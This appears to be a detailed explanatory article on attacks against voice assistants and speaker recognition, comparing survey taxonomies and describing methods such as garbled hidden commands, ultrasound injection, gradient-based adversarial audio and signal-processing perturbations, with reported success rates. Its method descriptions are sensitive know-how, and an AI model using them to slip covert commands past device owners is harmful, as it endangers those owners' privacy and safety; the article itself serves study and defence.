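# Attacks on voice processing systems: from denial of service to targeted over-the-air commands

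## How voice systems work and how attacks are measured

A voice processing system is software that transcribes speech, recognises who is speaking, or synthesises speech. Assistants such as Siri and Alexa transcribe a command before they act on it, some phones check the owner's voice before they wake, and navigation apps read directions aloud in a synthetic voice. Attackers can target these systems through sound by drowning out a command, altering a recording so that software transcribes words nobody spoke, or imitating an authorised speaker.

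A 2021 survey by Chang, Kuo and colleagues, *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), describes a shift in research from specialised, untargeted attacks that cause malfunctions to more general, targeted attacks that force an outcome the attacker chooses. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how voice systems work, since most attacks exploit one particular stage of the processing. It also requires checking how each study defines "success", because researchers count it in quite different ways.

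### From microphone to features

When someone says "turn on the light" to a smart speaker, the microphone converts air pressure into a voltage. Microphones distort the signal slightly, and ultrasound attacks depend on that distortion. A low-pass filter then removes high frequencies, and a converter measures the voltage at regular intervals, commonly 16,000 times a second. Sampling at that rate can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz, half the sampling rate. Any higher frequency that gets through the filter appears as a false tone in the lower range, an effect called aliasing. Many systems also use voice-activity detection to keep the parts that contain speech and drop the rest.

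A single sample carries almost no information about a vowel or a consonant, so the software cuts the signal into short overlapping frames. McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026) put the usual frame length at 10 to 30 milliseconds in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*. Whisper, OpenAI's 2022 speech recognition model, takes a 25-millisecond frame every 10 milliseconds. At 16,000 samples a second, each frame holds 400 samples and shares 240 with the next. A window function fades each frame at its edges to avoid artificial frequencies, and the overlap makes up for the faded parts.

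A Fourier transform then breaks each frame into its component frequencies. For a frame x of N samples and a window function w, the strength of the k-th frequency is

X(k) = | Σ w(n) · x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N) |, summed over n from 0 to N − 1.

The vertical bars keep the magnitude of each frequency and discard its phase, the position of the wave within its cycle. Two waveforms that sound different to a person can therefore produce very similar features, and some attacks exploit this.

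The next step compresses the frequency axis to resemble human hearing. People distinguish low pitches more finely than high ones, and the mel scale expresses this with a formula:

m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700)

Here f is the frequency in hertz and m is the pitch in mels. For a tone of 1,000 Hz, the bracket equals 2.4286, whose base-10 logarithm is 0.38535. Multiplying by 2,595 gives about 1,000 mel. This matches the scale's reference point, which *Speaker Identification using MFCC-Domain Support Vector Machine* (2010) gives as a 1,000 Hz tone, 40 decibels above the threshold of hearing. At 8,000 Hz the formula gives about 2,840 mel, so the lowest eighth of the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz takes up more than a third of the corresponding mel range.

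The software applies a bank of triangular filters, spaced evenly in mels, and each filter adds up the energy in its band. Whisper originally used 80 bands and later versions use 128, according to *DiCoW* (2025), a paper on adapting the model to recordings with several speakers. A logarithm then compresses the energies, much as the ear compresses loudness, to produce a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of numbers with time along one side and pitch along the other. Older systems often add a discrete cosine transform, which condenses each column into a few numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients.

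The mel formula printed in the survey *SoK* by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) mistakenly uses the intensity of a frequency component instead of its frequency. The mel scale changes the spacing of frequencies, and a later step takes the logarithm of the intensity.

### From features to words

Recognisers differ most in how they turn this grid into text. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) describes the older pipeline as a chain of three separately trained models. An acoustic model estimated which phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) each frame contained, a pronunciation model assembled phonemes into words, and a language model estimated which words were likely to follow one another. Neural networks replaced the acoustic model first and later most of the chain.

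DeepSpeech, the target of many early attacks, comes from the middle of this development. It processes 50 frames a second and, for each one, outputs a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol (–). A decoder converts these probabilities into a phrase. It merges consecutive repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "l l o – o k" becomes "look", while "l l o o k" becomes "lok". Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame and then applies these two rules. Beam search tracks many candidate sequences at once and picks the phrase with the highest overall probability, often with help from a language model. The choice of decoder can determine whether an attack works, because beam search may pick a different phrase from greedy decoding.

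Whisper works differently. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. The model takes audio in 30-second segments, which come to 3,000 frames each. Two convolutional layers halve that number, and an encoder converts the frames into a sequence of internal representations, h. A decoder then writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) states the rule compactly:

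pᵢ = P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, h, c)

The probability of the next token depends on all previous tokens, the audio, and a set of prompt tokens c. The prompt tokens specify, among other things, the language and whether to transcribe or translate. Another special token marks a segment without speech. A single network thus does work that older systems gave to separate components, including a voice-activity detector and a language model.

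This design changes what an attacker can target. DeepSpeech can output at most one character per frame, so the transcript of a one-second clip has at most 50 characters. Whisper has no such link between frames and letters. A wrong early token can influence everything after it, and the transcript stops whenever the decoder produces its end token, even if the speaker has not finished. Speech-language models pass audio into a large language model that may answer or act on it directly.

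Speaker recognition uses the same early stages as speech recognition but analyzes who is speaking rather than what they said. The network typically reduces a recording to an embedding, a fixed-length vector that represents the voice. Identification compares this vector with those of many enrolled speakers and picks the best match. Verification compares it only with the claimed speaker's vector and accepts if the similarity exceeds a threshold. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) used a threshold of 0.25 with the open-source toolkit SpeechBrain. Lowering the threshold reduces rejections of the real speaker but makes it easier for an impostor to be accepted. Some systems are text-dependent, meaning the speaker must say a fixed phrase such as "Hey Siri".

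Speech synthesis systems, by contrast, generate speech. A text-to-speech system takes its content from written text, and a voice conversion system takes it from someone else's speech. In both, a speaker encoder extracts the characteristics of a voice from sample recordings, and a decoder combines them with the content to produce new audio. Attackers use synthesis against speaker recognition. Synthesis systems can also be attacked, as when a person alters recordings of their own voice so that cloning software copies it badly.

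### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong, missing or unusable in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the system gives the output the attacker chose. Abdullah and colleagues give the example of a recording of the word "lock". Any other transcript satisfies an untargeted attacker, but a targeted attacker might need exactly "open". They add that targets vary in difficulty, with "clock" probably easier to reach than "open" because it sounds more like "lock".

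The untargeted definition is very loose for transcription. Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that changing "test sentence" to "test sentense" meets it but gains the attacker almost nothing. A better test is whether the attack causes denial of service, meaning that a legitimate user cannot get correct or timely service. One wrong digit in a dictated dose of medicine may meet this test, but one misspelling in a dictated letter does not.

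Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have full knowledge of the model, including its internal weights. In a black-box attack, they have access to its outputs at most. Depending on the service, these may be probabilities for several transcripts, a single transcript, or a plain yes or no. Abdullah and colleagues add two more cases. A grey-box attacker knows some components of the system, such as how it extracts features. A no-box attacker cannot even query the system, which is the position of someone trying to evade transcription of tapped phone calls.

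The third thing to establish about any attack is how the audio reaches the system. In a digital attack, the system receives an audio file or stream exactly as the attacker made it. A telephone line compresses the signal, drops packets and adds static. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the audio into a room, and a microphone picks it up along with echoes and background noise. A perturbation that works as a file may fail over a telephone line or over the air.

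### Attacks as optimisation

Many attacks take an ordinary recording x and add a perturbation δ, a small change to its samples. The attacker wants the model F to output a chosen target t, and wants listeners to notice as little as possible. Abdullah and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem, here in slightly simplified notation:

minimise over δ: L(F(x + δ), t) + c · ‖δ‖

The loss L measures how far the model's output is from the target. It falls as the target becomes more probable. The second term, ‖δ‖, measures the size of the perturbation, and the constant c sets how heavily size counts. A large c favours quiet perturbations that may fail, and a small c favours louder ones that succeed. (Carlini and Wagner attach the constant to the loss instead, which reverses its effect.)

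With white-box access, the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how a slight change to each audio sample would raise or lower it. The attacker nudges every sample in the direction that lowers the loss, runs the model again and repeats until the model outputs the target. Developers train neural networks with the same kind of procedure, but they adjust the model's weights instead of the audio. For speech, the gradient has to pass back through the mel features, and the decoder's final search has no useful gradient. Attackers therefore minimize a substitute, such as the CTC loss that developers use to train models like DeepSpeech. Without white-box access, an attacker must estimate gradients from repeated queries or build the attack on another model and hope it transfers.

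An untargeted attacker has no target, so the correct transcript y takes its place and the loss changes sign:

minimise over δ: −L(F(x + δ), y) + c · ‖δ‖

This pushes the output away from the correct result but not toward any particular wrong one. Most loss functions have no upper limit, so the attacker also needs a rule for when to stop. A hard cap on the perturbation, ‖δ‖ < ε, can replace the penalty, and Wang and colleagues state the general problem that way.

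Some attacks don't involve optimisation. Some of these use simple signal processing that garbles speech for people but leaves its features largely intact. A replay attack plays back a recording of the victim.

### Measuring the damage

The standard measure for transcription is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I count the substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words actually spoken. Suppose a user says "turn off the kitchen light" and the system transcribes "turn on the kitchen light". One of five words is wrong, so the word error rate is 1/5, or 20%. Had the system merely dropped "the", the rate would also be 20%, yet the command would still have worked. The measure counts words and ignores consequences. Because insertions count as errors, it can even exceed 100%.

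A word error rate under attack is also hard to interpret without the rate before the attack. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) list rough error rates of 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks and 25.5% for dinner-party conversation picked up by distant microphones. An attack that brought the rate to 30% would add almost 29 percentage points for the audiobooks but less than 5 for the conversation. Text formatting also affects the measurement. Radford and colleagues found that standardising the text before scoring, for instance by making the spacing of contractions consistent, cut measured error rates by up to 50% on several datasets.

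For the size of a perturbation, researchers usually give a level in decibels relative to the speech:

level = 20 log₁₀(amplitude of perturbation / amplitude of speech)

If the perturbation's amplitude is 1% of the speech's, the ratio is 0.01, its logarithm is −2, and the level is −40 dB. At 10% the level is −20 dB, and at 0 dB the perturbation is as strong as the speech. Papers that report a signal-to-noise ratio reverse the sign, so −40 dB becomes 40 dB. They may also average over the whole recording, whereas Carlini and Wagner compare the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the speech. Neither method shows whether a person would notice the perturbation, since a hiss that loud music covers may be audible in a pause. Loudspeaker volumes, such as the 75 dBA in some of Wang and colleagues' tests, use a different scale, which measures sound pressure against a fixed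 reference near the threshold of hearing.

Success rates are hard to compare, partly because target phrases differ in length. Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character in the target phrase required about 0.1 dB more distortion, so twenty more characters would require a perturbation roughly 26% larger in amplitude. Wang and colleagues found that length helped with garbled commands. Recognisers missed short wake-up phrases but recovered "turn on airplane mode", apparently because the longer phrase supplied context.

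The scoring rule matters at least as much. Carlini and Wagner counted a success only if the transcript matched the target exactly, so a phrase with one wrong or extra character failed, though an assistant might well have carried it out. When they refined their perturbations for a greedy decoder, beam search often produced transcripts close to the target but not identical, and a more lenient rule would have given some credit for these. In their over-the-air tests of adversarial examples, Wang and colleagues counted only the cases in which the audio triggered the malicious command.

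Results also vary with distance, background noise and equipment, which many papers do not document. In open space, sound pressure halves with each doubling of distance, so success at 50 centimetres is weak evidence that an attack would work across a living room. Reports of the attacker's effort are also incomplete. In Abdullah and colleagues' main table of attacks, 13 of the 18 entries lack the number of queries because the original papers did not provide it.

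An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the test conditions. Wang and colleagues tested an older technique, "hidden commands" that sound like noise to people. When they uploaded the samples as files, 9 or 10 out of 10 fooled the transcription services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. When they played the samples from a loudspeaker half a metre away, between 0 and 2 out of 10 worked on Google Home, the Amazon Echo, Siri, Bixby and Cortana. This drop cannot be attributed to playback through the air alone, because the consumer products may also filter and reject audio differently from the services that accept files. With ten samples per system, each rate is also imprecise. For example, 9 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

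## How attacks are classified

Researchers classify attacks on voice systems by the harm they do, the route the sound takes, the attacker's knowledge, or what a bystander hears. Chang and colleagues claim that research moved from untargeted disruption to targeted control. Testing this claim requires counting attacks of each kind, so the result depends on the classification scheme. Chang and colleagues labelled 18 papers under their own scheme, so the claim can be tested on evidence they chose.

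### Five dimensions of an attack

Chang and colleagues describe each attack by its consequence, domain, generality, knowledge and mechanism.

Attacks can be classified by their consequence as denial of service, targeted control or leakage of information. Denial of service covers any case in which a legitimate user tries to use the system and gets an incorrect result, for example because a jamming signal drowns out the command. In targeted control, the attacker obtains a chosen output, whether or not a user is speaking. In leakage, the attacker collects voice data or learns about the user's behaviour. One paper, for example, analyses the network traffic of smart speakers to work out whether anyone is at home.

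The survey classifies attacks by domain as physical (over-the-air) or digital. An attack is universal if it works against both speech recognition and speaker recognition and would probably extend to other commercial models. It is specific if it works only against a particular group of systems. The survey describes the attacker's knowledge only as black-box or white-box. A white-box attack requires knowledge of the components, setup and learning algorithm, but not always the model's parameters.

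The survey divides attacks into four mechanisms. Hidden voice commands are sounds that the system recognises as speech but people do not, and attackers usually build them from scratch. "Synthetic speech" is the survey's confusing name for adversarial examples, which start from a valid recording. Speaker impersonation covers human mimicry, voice conversion, replay and computer-generated imitations of a person's voice, which most readers would call synthetic speech. Side-channel attacks exploit information that a system leaks because of how it is built.

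The survey's abstract mentions text-to-speech software among the applications people rely on, but its description of voice processing systems covers only speech recognition and speaker recognition. The survey treats speech synthesis as a tool for attackers, never as a target. Its scheme therefore has no obvious place for someone who alters recordings of their own voice to degrade any clone made from them.

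### Three other schemes

*A taxonomy of attacks via the speech interface* (Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith, 2018) classifies attacks by how a human listener perceives them. Overt attacks use plain speech that anyone in the room would recognise as a command. Covert attacks hide the command in what a person hears as silence, noise, music, "nonsense" or "missense". Nonsense combines real words or speech sounds without conveying a meaning, and missense is speech that seems to be about something else. In *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech*, Bispham (2020) argues that these categories will stay stable while the technical weaknesses behind them change. She also considers them unambiguous, which is harder to accept because, as she notes, a command hidden in a foreign language would count as missense or nonsense depending on whether the listener understands that language.

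The perceptual scheme separates silence from noise, while Chang and colleagues put both under hidden voice commands. But the perceptual scheme assumes the attacker wants a command carried out, so it doesn't cover microphone jamming. *Attack and Defence Modelling for Attacks via the Speech Interface* (2019), by the same three authors, divides the attacker's goals into extracting data, entering data and causing a physical action. Making an assistant read out someone's calendar is data extraction in this scheme, but Chang and colleagues could count it as targeted control, leakage or both.

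Abdullah and colleagues cover only evasion attacks, which manipulate the input to a finished model. They record an attack's method separately from whether it is targeted, and divide the methods into four groups. Direct optimisation uses the model's gradients, while indirect optimisation estimates them from queries. The other two groups are signal processing and a miscellaneous category that includes attacks on the microphone. The resulting audio may be inaudible, noisy or "clean", meaning that it sounds like ordinary speech or music to a listener.

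Attacks can also be classified by how much of the input an attacker has to change and how much of the output changes as a result. An attack that garbles a whole sentence by altering one phoneme has phoneme-level input and sentence-level output, while one that must alter the whole sentence to change a single word has sentence-level input and word-level output. None of the other schemes includes this distinction.

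Both 2020–21 surveys reported no known poisoning attacks on voice systems, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. Poisoning is one of four main families in Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*. The others are adversarial perturbations, deepfakes, and "adversarial spoofing", which combines a fake voice with perturbations that also fool the software meant to detect fakes. A revised version covers work up to March 2026 and draws on 86 studies selected from 4,957 search results. It leaves out papers only on speech recognition.

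Kamel and colleagues also classify attacks by phase, either training or inference (use of the finished model), and by complexity, on a scale from 0 to 4. An unmodified replay is level 0, a plain text-to-speech imitation is level 1, and an attack that adapts to the system's responses is level 4. They concede that voice authentication based on large language models fits their scheme poorly, since spoken instructions might redirect such a model's reasoning.

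Some terms also have different meanings in different schemes. Chang and colleagues call an attack universal if it works on both kinds of recognition system. Kamel and colleagues use the term for a single perturbation or method that works across many inputs, speakers or models. They also describe attacks made through telephone calls as "over-the-line", a term that Abdullah and colleagues reserve for attacks delivered as audio files. Kamel and colleagues call an attack grey-box if the attacker can see a service's confidence scores, although many researchers would call it black-box.

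### Three attacks compared

Three attacks show how much the labels depend on the scheme. DolphinAttack (2017) sends spoken commands to a device by ultrasound. Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered audio files so that DeepSpeech produced a phrase they had chosen. Kenansville (2019), by Abdullah and others, uses signal processing to make software mistranscribe speech that still sounds normal to people. The first five rows of the table give the labels that Chang and colleagues assigned.

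| Dimension | DolphinAttack | Carlini and Wagner | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Targeted control, denial of service | Denial of service | Denial of service |
| Domain | Physical | Digital | Digital |
| Generality | Universal | Specific | Universal |
| Knowledge | White-box | White-box | Black-box |
| Mechanism | Hidden voice command | "Synthetic speech" | "Synthetic speech" |
| Goal (Abdullah and colleagues) | Targeted | Targeted | Untargeted |
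| Knowledge (Abdullah and colleagues) | Black-box | White-box | No-box |
| Method (Abdullah and colleagues) | Miscellaneous | Direct optimisation | Signal processing |
| Medium (Abdullah and colleagues) | Air | File | File, telephone |
| Perception (Bispham) | Silence | Music, missense | No category |
| Phase (Kamel and colleagues) | Inference | Inference | Inference |

Carlini and Wagner's attack and Kenansville have the same consequence and mechanism in the first five rows. They differ in the goal and method rows because Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the model's weights to force a chosen phrase, while Kenansville causes errors without access to the model. The perception row has two entries for Carlini and Wagner because they hid phrases in both music and speech. It has none for Kenansville, which issues no command.

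### Did research move from disruption to control?

In their discussion of trends, Chang and colleagues write that early papers aimed to deny service, but they cite no examples there. Their table of labels should show the shift if it happened. Counting its entries by year gives the following:

| Year | Entries | Targeted control, alone or with another consequence | Denial of service only | Universal |
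|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2018 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2019 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2020 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2021 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three papers from 2017 are labelled as both targeted control and denial of service. The five papers labelled as denial of service alone date from 2018 to 2020, so the purely disruptive attacks come later, the opposite of the claimed order. Every 2017 entry is universal and only two of the six from 2020 are, although the abstract also describes a move from specialised to more general attacks.

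The survey wrongly classifies Carlini and Wagner's paper as a denial-of-service attack, although its own bibliography gives the paper's subtitle as "Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text". The other four papers in that category describe purely disruptive attacks, and all date from 2019 or later.

The broad definition of denial of service may explain the mistake. If any incorrect result counts, then a recording that the software transcribes as the attacker's phrase also denies its original speaker a correct transcript. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) lists denial of service among the possible harms and gives the example of a command that switches the victim's phone to airplane mode. That attack is targeted even though its outcome is denial of service, because the attacker has to get one exact command recognised. The double labels of 2017 are therefore not evidence of early untargeted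 work.

The table is a small and uneven sample. Judging by their titles, three of its 18 entries are reviews or defences, including one on "defeating" hidden commands. Removing them would not change the 2017 row or the five denial-of-service entries. The table also omits work from before 2017.

The older work also suggests that targeted control was a goal from the start and that research on untargeted errors developed alongside it. Kamel and colleagues date the first documented attack on voice authentication to the 1990s, when researchers got past speaker verification by replaying a recording. This attack is targeted because the attacker wants the system to accept one particular person's voice. Bispham and colleagues cite a 2014 attack in which a malicious phone app plays voice commands while the owner is away. In Abdullah and colleagues' table, which includes garbled commands from 2015 and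 2016, 17 of the 18 attacks are targeted, and the only untargeted one is Kenansville, from 2019. None of these surveys covers the whole literature, and all of them may be missing early work on jamming.

### Why a chosen output is harder to force

Chang and colleagues do have a sound reason to expect disruption first. To deny service, an attacker needs only a "garbage value", while control requires precision. The optimisation problem makes this exact. If x is a recording, y its correct transcript and t any other transcript, then

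min { ‖δ‖ : F(x + δ) ≠ y } ≤ min { ‖δ‖ : F(x + δ) = t }

The left side is the smallest perturbation that causes any error, and the right side is the smallest that produces t. Any perturbation that produces t also causes an error, so an untargeted attacker can use every solution available to a targeted one, and usually many more. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ possible five-word transcripts. An untargeted attack can produce any of them except the correct one, while a targeted attack must produce t.

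How much harder a targeted attack is than an untargeted one depends on more than the number of wrong outputs. If the target is the easiest error to cause, the two attacks are equally hard. In speaker verification the gap can disappear, because the only wrong answer to an impostor's recording is acceptance. Identification among 1,000 enrolled people leaves 999 wrong names. Kamel and colleagues explain the difference in terms of embeddings, where a targeted attacker has to reach one person's region while an untargeted attacker only has to cross some boundary.

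The search for audio that produces a chosen transcript can also fail. Abdullah and colleagues note that gradient methods may get stuck before they reach the target, and that recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next, force the attacker to consider every time step at once. The results they collected up to 2020 are consistent with this. Kenansville was the only attack shown to work over a telephone network, and it could not produce a chosen transcript. Nobody had yet made a targeted attack that sounded clean using signal processing alone.

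All of this applies to an attacker who must start from a given recording and keep it sounding much the same. An attacker who supplies the whole sound can use a real command, which the system already transcribes as intended. The 2014 phone app worked this way. DolphinAttack also starts from ordinary spoken commands, and the hard part is getting them through the microphone without anyone hearing them. This is probably why targeted attacks could come first, even though altering a given recording to produce a chosen phrase is harder than altering it to cause any wrong transcription.

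### From files to rooms, and from open to closed models

Chang and colleagues also claim that attacks became more practical. They write that early adversarial examples needed white-box access and entered the system as files, whereas later ones worked over the air or without knowledge of the model. Their table gives this some support. The three adversarial-example papers from 2018 and 2019 describe only digital attacks, while two of the three from 2020 describe attacks that also work physically. The 2018 paper describes a white-box attack, and four of the five papers from 2019 and 2020 include black-box attacks.

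Their choice of examples is less careful. They use the same 2019 paper to illustrate recent black-box attacks and, in the next sentence, early attacks delivered by file. They also cite DolphinAttack as an early white-box attack injected digitally, although their table correctly lists it as physical.

The white-box label for DolphinAttack is wrong too. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot touch the target device, change its settings or install software on it. The attacker has studied another unit of the same model, and so knows hardware characteristics such as how the microphone responds to different frequencies. The researchers tested closed commercial assistants, including Siri and Alexa, and wrote that it was unclear which features Siri used to identify a voice. They therefore did not know the learning algorithm, as Chang and colleagues' definition of white-box requires. Abdullah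 and colleagues call the attack black-box, which fits better, but their categories of knowledge, which run from the task to the decoder, leave out the microphone. A more precise label would be black-box for the machine-learning model, with detailed knowledge of the hardware.

Chang and colleagues see similar progress in hidden voice commands, speaker impersonation and side channels. The table has only one entry each for impersonation and side channels, too few to show a trend. For hidden commands, once the DolphinAttack label is corrected, all three papers from 2017 are physical and black-box, which leaves no room for improvement on these two measures. The move toward practical attacks is therefore clearest for adversarial examples, but it remains incomplete. Kamel and colleagues conclude from work up to March 2026 that perturbations against voice authentication are effective with full access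 to the model but often fail over the air.

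## Garbled commands, from 2015

### Plain commands from a loudspeaker

The simplest attack on a voice assistant is to play a spoken command near it. Burger King did this in April 2017 with a 15-second American television commercial, which ended with a spokesperson saying "Okay Google" and asking what the Whopper burger was. Google Home speakers in viewers' homes then read aloud from the Whopper's Wikipedia page, as Price (2017) describes in *Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy*.

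Burger King had not worked with Google on the commercial, which stopped activating the speakers within hours. According to Digiday, the company then aired a revised version on two late-night shows, and it set off the speakers again. Roberts (2017), in *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home*, instead reports that Google prevented the late-night broadcast from working. The answer to the commercial's question came from Wikipedia, and people soon altered the page to list fictitious and disgusting ingredients, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home*.

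Broadcasts had already caused similar trouble by accident. A 2014 commercial in which an actor said "Xbox on" switched on viewers' consoles, according to Entrepreneur. American law apparently did little to discourage anyone from doing this on purpose. Roberts concluded that nothing could stop other companies from copying Burger King. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had asked the Federal Trade Commission to examine always-on devices, but the commission declined to investigate.

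If an attacker plays a plain command, the device's owner can hear and cancel it. Assistants of the time mostly did not check who was speaking, so an alert owner was often the only safeguard. Researchers therefore looked for sounds that a device would recognise as a command but a person would not.

### Removing what people need to hear

*Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) is named after a phrase that Google Now, Google's assistant at the time, often mistook for "OK Google". The paper describes a hypothetical attacker who plays a strange noise through an elevator's loudspeaker. The passengers hear nothing they recognise as speech, but their phones send text messages to a premium-rate number or open a web page that installs malware. The attacker could also switch every phone in the area to airplane mode.

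Feature extraction discards information, so many different sounds produce nearly the same features. The attack exploited this by extracting unusually coarse features from a recorded command and then reconstructing a sound from them. The reconstruction kept roughly what a speech recogniser needs, but it added noise and lost much of the remaining detail, which people use to understand speech.

This was a black-box attack, because the researchers did not know how Google's recogniser worked. They submitted garbled recordings to it and looked at the transcripts. Two of the researchers then listened to about 500 candidates each and picked 105 for others to judge. The team narrowed these down further with help from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks.

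For the final test, the researchers played the selected commands from loudspeakers about 30 centimetres from a Samsung Galaxy S4 in a fairly quiet room. The commands activated the assistant, placed a call, sent a text message and opened two websites. All of the recordings worked, but the researchers had chosen them from a much larger set, so the test is weak evidence of how often garbling succeeds.

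To measure how well people understood the commands, Vaidya and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to transcribe normal and garbled versions. They counted the phonemes they would have to change, insert or delete to turn each answer into the correct phrase, and divided that count by the phrase's length. The median score for the normal "OK Google" was 0, a perfect answer. For the garbled version it was 1, which the researchers took to mean complete misunderstanding. (They give the length of "OK Google" as two phonemes, although it has about eight, so they may have counted words by mistake.) The gap was smaller for longer commands, where context helped. More people recognised the address of Facebook than that of xkcd, a less popular website.

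### Testing across a room

Four of the same researchers joined a larger team for a follow-up study, *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016). The team repeated the black-box attack against a newer version of Google's recogniser under harder conditions. They placed loudspeakers about three metres from a Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6 in a conference room, and played recorded noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall. The table shows how often the phones recognised three commands and how often Mechanical Turk workers understood them. For the phones, the commands were 15 decibels louder than the background noise.

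| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, garbled | People, normal | People, garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Garbling worked best on "OK Google", which the phones recognised as reliably as the normal recording, while human understanding fell by about three quarters. It failed on "call 911", which people understood slightly better than the normal recording. The researchers admitted that they had wrongly judged this sample unintelligible before the test. Anyone who knows the text of a garbled recording hears it differently, so an attacker is a poor judge of whether a victim will understand it.

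The phones also did not detect speech when the command came from more than 3.5 metres away or was less than 5 decibels louder than the background. The commands measured about 88 decibels next to the phones, loud enough that anyone nearby would notice them.

### Designing a sound for one model

The 2016 paper also introduced a white-box attack on the open-source recogniser CMU Sphinx. Sphinx assigns each frame of audio a probability of belonging to a given part of a phoneme, and then finds the most likely sequence of words. The researchers knew all the model's parameters and first used them to imitate the features of a recorded command more precisely, but the results were no better than those of the black-box attack.

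They then stopped imitating a recording. They wrote out the phonemes of the phrase they wanted and searched for any sound that Sphinx would interpret as that sequence. In simplified notation, they looked for a sound x that would

maximise over x: Σ log P(fᵢ(x) | qᵢ), summed over all frames i

where fᵢ(x) stands for the features of frame i and qᵢ for the part of a phoneme that the attacker wants Sphinx to find there. A recorded command has one particular sequence of features, but many other sequences also score well under the model, and some of them sound nothing like speech. The researchers also made each phoneme about a third of its usual length. Sphinx tolerates this better than people do.

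The resulting files fooled Sphinx directly but failed when played aloud, partly because they contained spikes too sharp for a loudspeaker to reproduce. The researchers solved this by repeatedly playing the sound through the loudspeaker, recording it and correcting the difference. This took 32 hours for the command "okay google, take a picture", and the result was tailored to that loudspeaker. Sphinx recognised it in 82 of 100 attempts from half a metre away in a very quiet room. All 100 attempts used the same sound, so the figure shows that playback was fairly consistent, not that 82% of commands would work.

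Human listeners did far worse with these commands than with the black-box ones. Only 1 of 377 transcriptions had the right meaning, compared with 74% for normal speech. In another test, Carlini and colleagues placed a garbled phrase between two ordinary ones, and only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it. The researchers concluded that most listeners did not think the sound was speech.

### What listeners can still make out

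Transcribing an unfamiliar sound is hard, and people may notice more than they can write down. In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2022) generated new recordings with the same white-box method. Participants who heard each one only once transcribed 0.6% correctly, which agrees with the earlier result. Other participants did easier tasks with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%.

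Participants heard a garbled phrase played forwards and backwards, and identified which version contained English 71% of the time. They also chose the missing last word of a familiar phrase, such as "it is no use crying over spilled", with 68% accuracy. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the phrase, they recognised it about 35% of the time. They solved 65% of simple sums posed in garbled speech, even though a single misheard word could make the answer wrong.

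These results undermine the claim that listeners hear only noise, but they don't show that a passenger in an elevator would understand a command. The participants knew that the recordings contained hidden English, listened closely and had answers to choose from. Still, an owner who catches only the digits "9-1-1" may realise what the phone is about to do.

### Attacking the signal processing

The white-box method was slow and tied to one model and one loudspeaker. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) presents a method meant to work on many systems without any knowledge of their models. It relies on the processing steps that most voice systems share.

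A Fourier transform describes each frequency in a frame with two numbers, a and b. Most systems keep only the magnitude, √(a² + b²). The pairs (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a magnitude of 5, so these systems cannot distinguish them, although their waveforms differ. Two of the paper's four families of alteration exploit this. One reverses very short slices of the recording in time, which preserves the magnitude of each frequency within a slice but breaks up the smooth flow of speech. The other keeps the magnitudes and randomises the phases.

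Of the remaining two families, one adds high-pitched tones that can distract listeners from the speech but are filtered out before the system analyses the sound. The other speeds up the command to a rate that software can still process but people find difficult to follow. An attacker can combine several of these alterations. Creating a sample takes seconds instead of hours.

Abdullah and colleagues tested ten systems that transcribed speech and two that recognised speakers. Seven of the 12 were commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft and IBM. The researchers fooled all 12 when they submitted the sounds as files. The paper gives a success rate of 100% for every phrase, which means that at least one garbled version of each phrase worked, not that every version did. The researchers left out wake-up phrases such as "OK Google" because recognisers are especially sensitive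 to them, so including them would have made the attack look stronger.

The garbled recordings still passed as the original speaker's voice in the tests of speaker recognition. The attacker needs a recording of the victim that the system already accepts, so this is essentially a replay attack in which listeners have trouble understanding the words.

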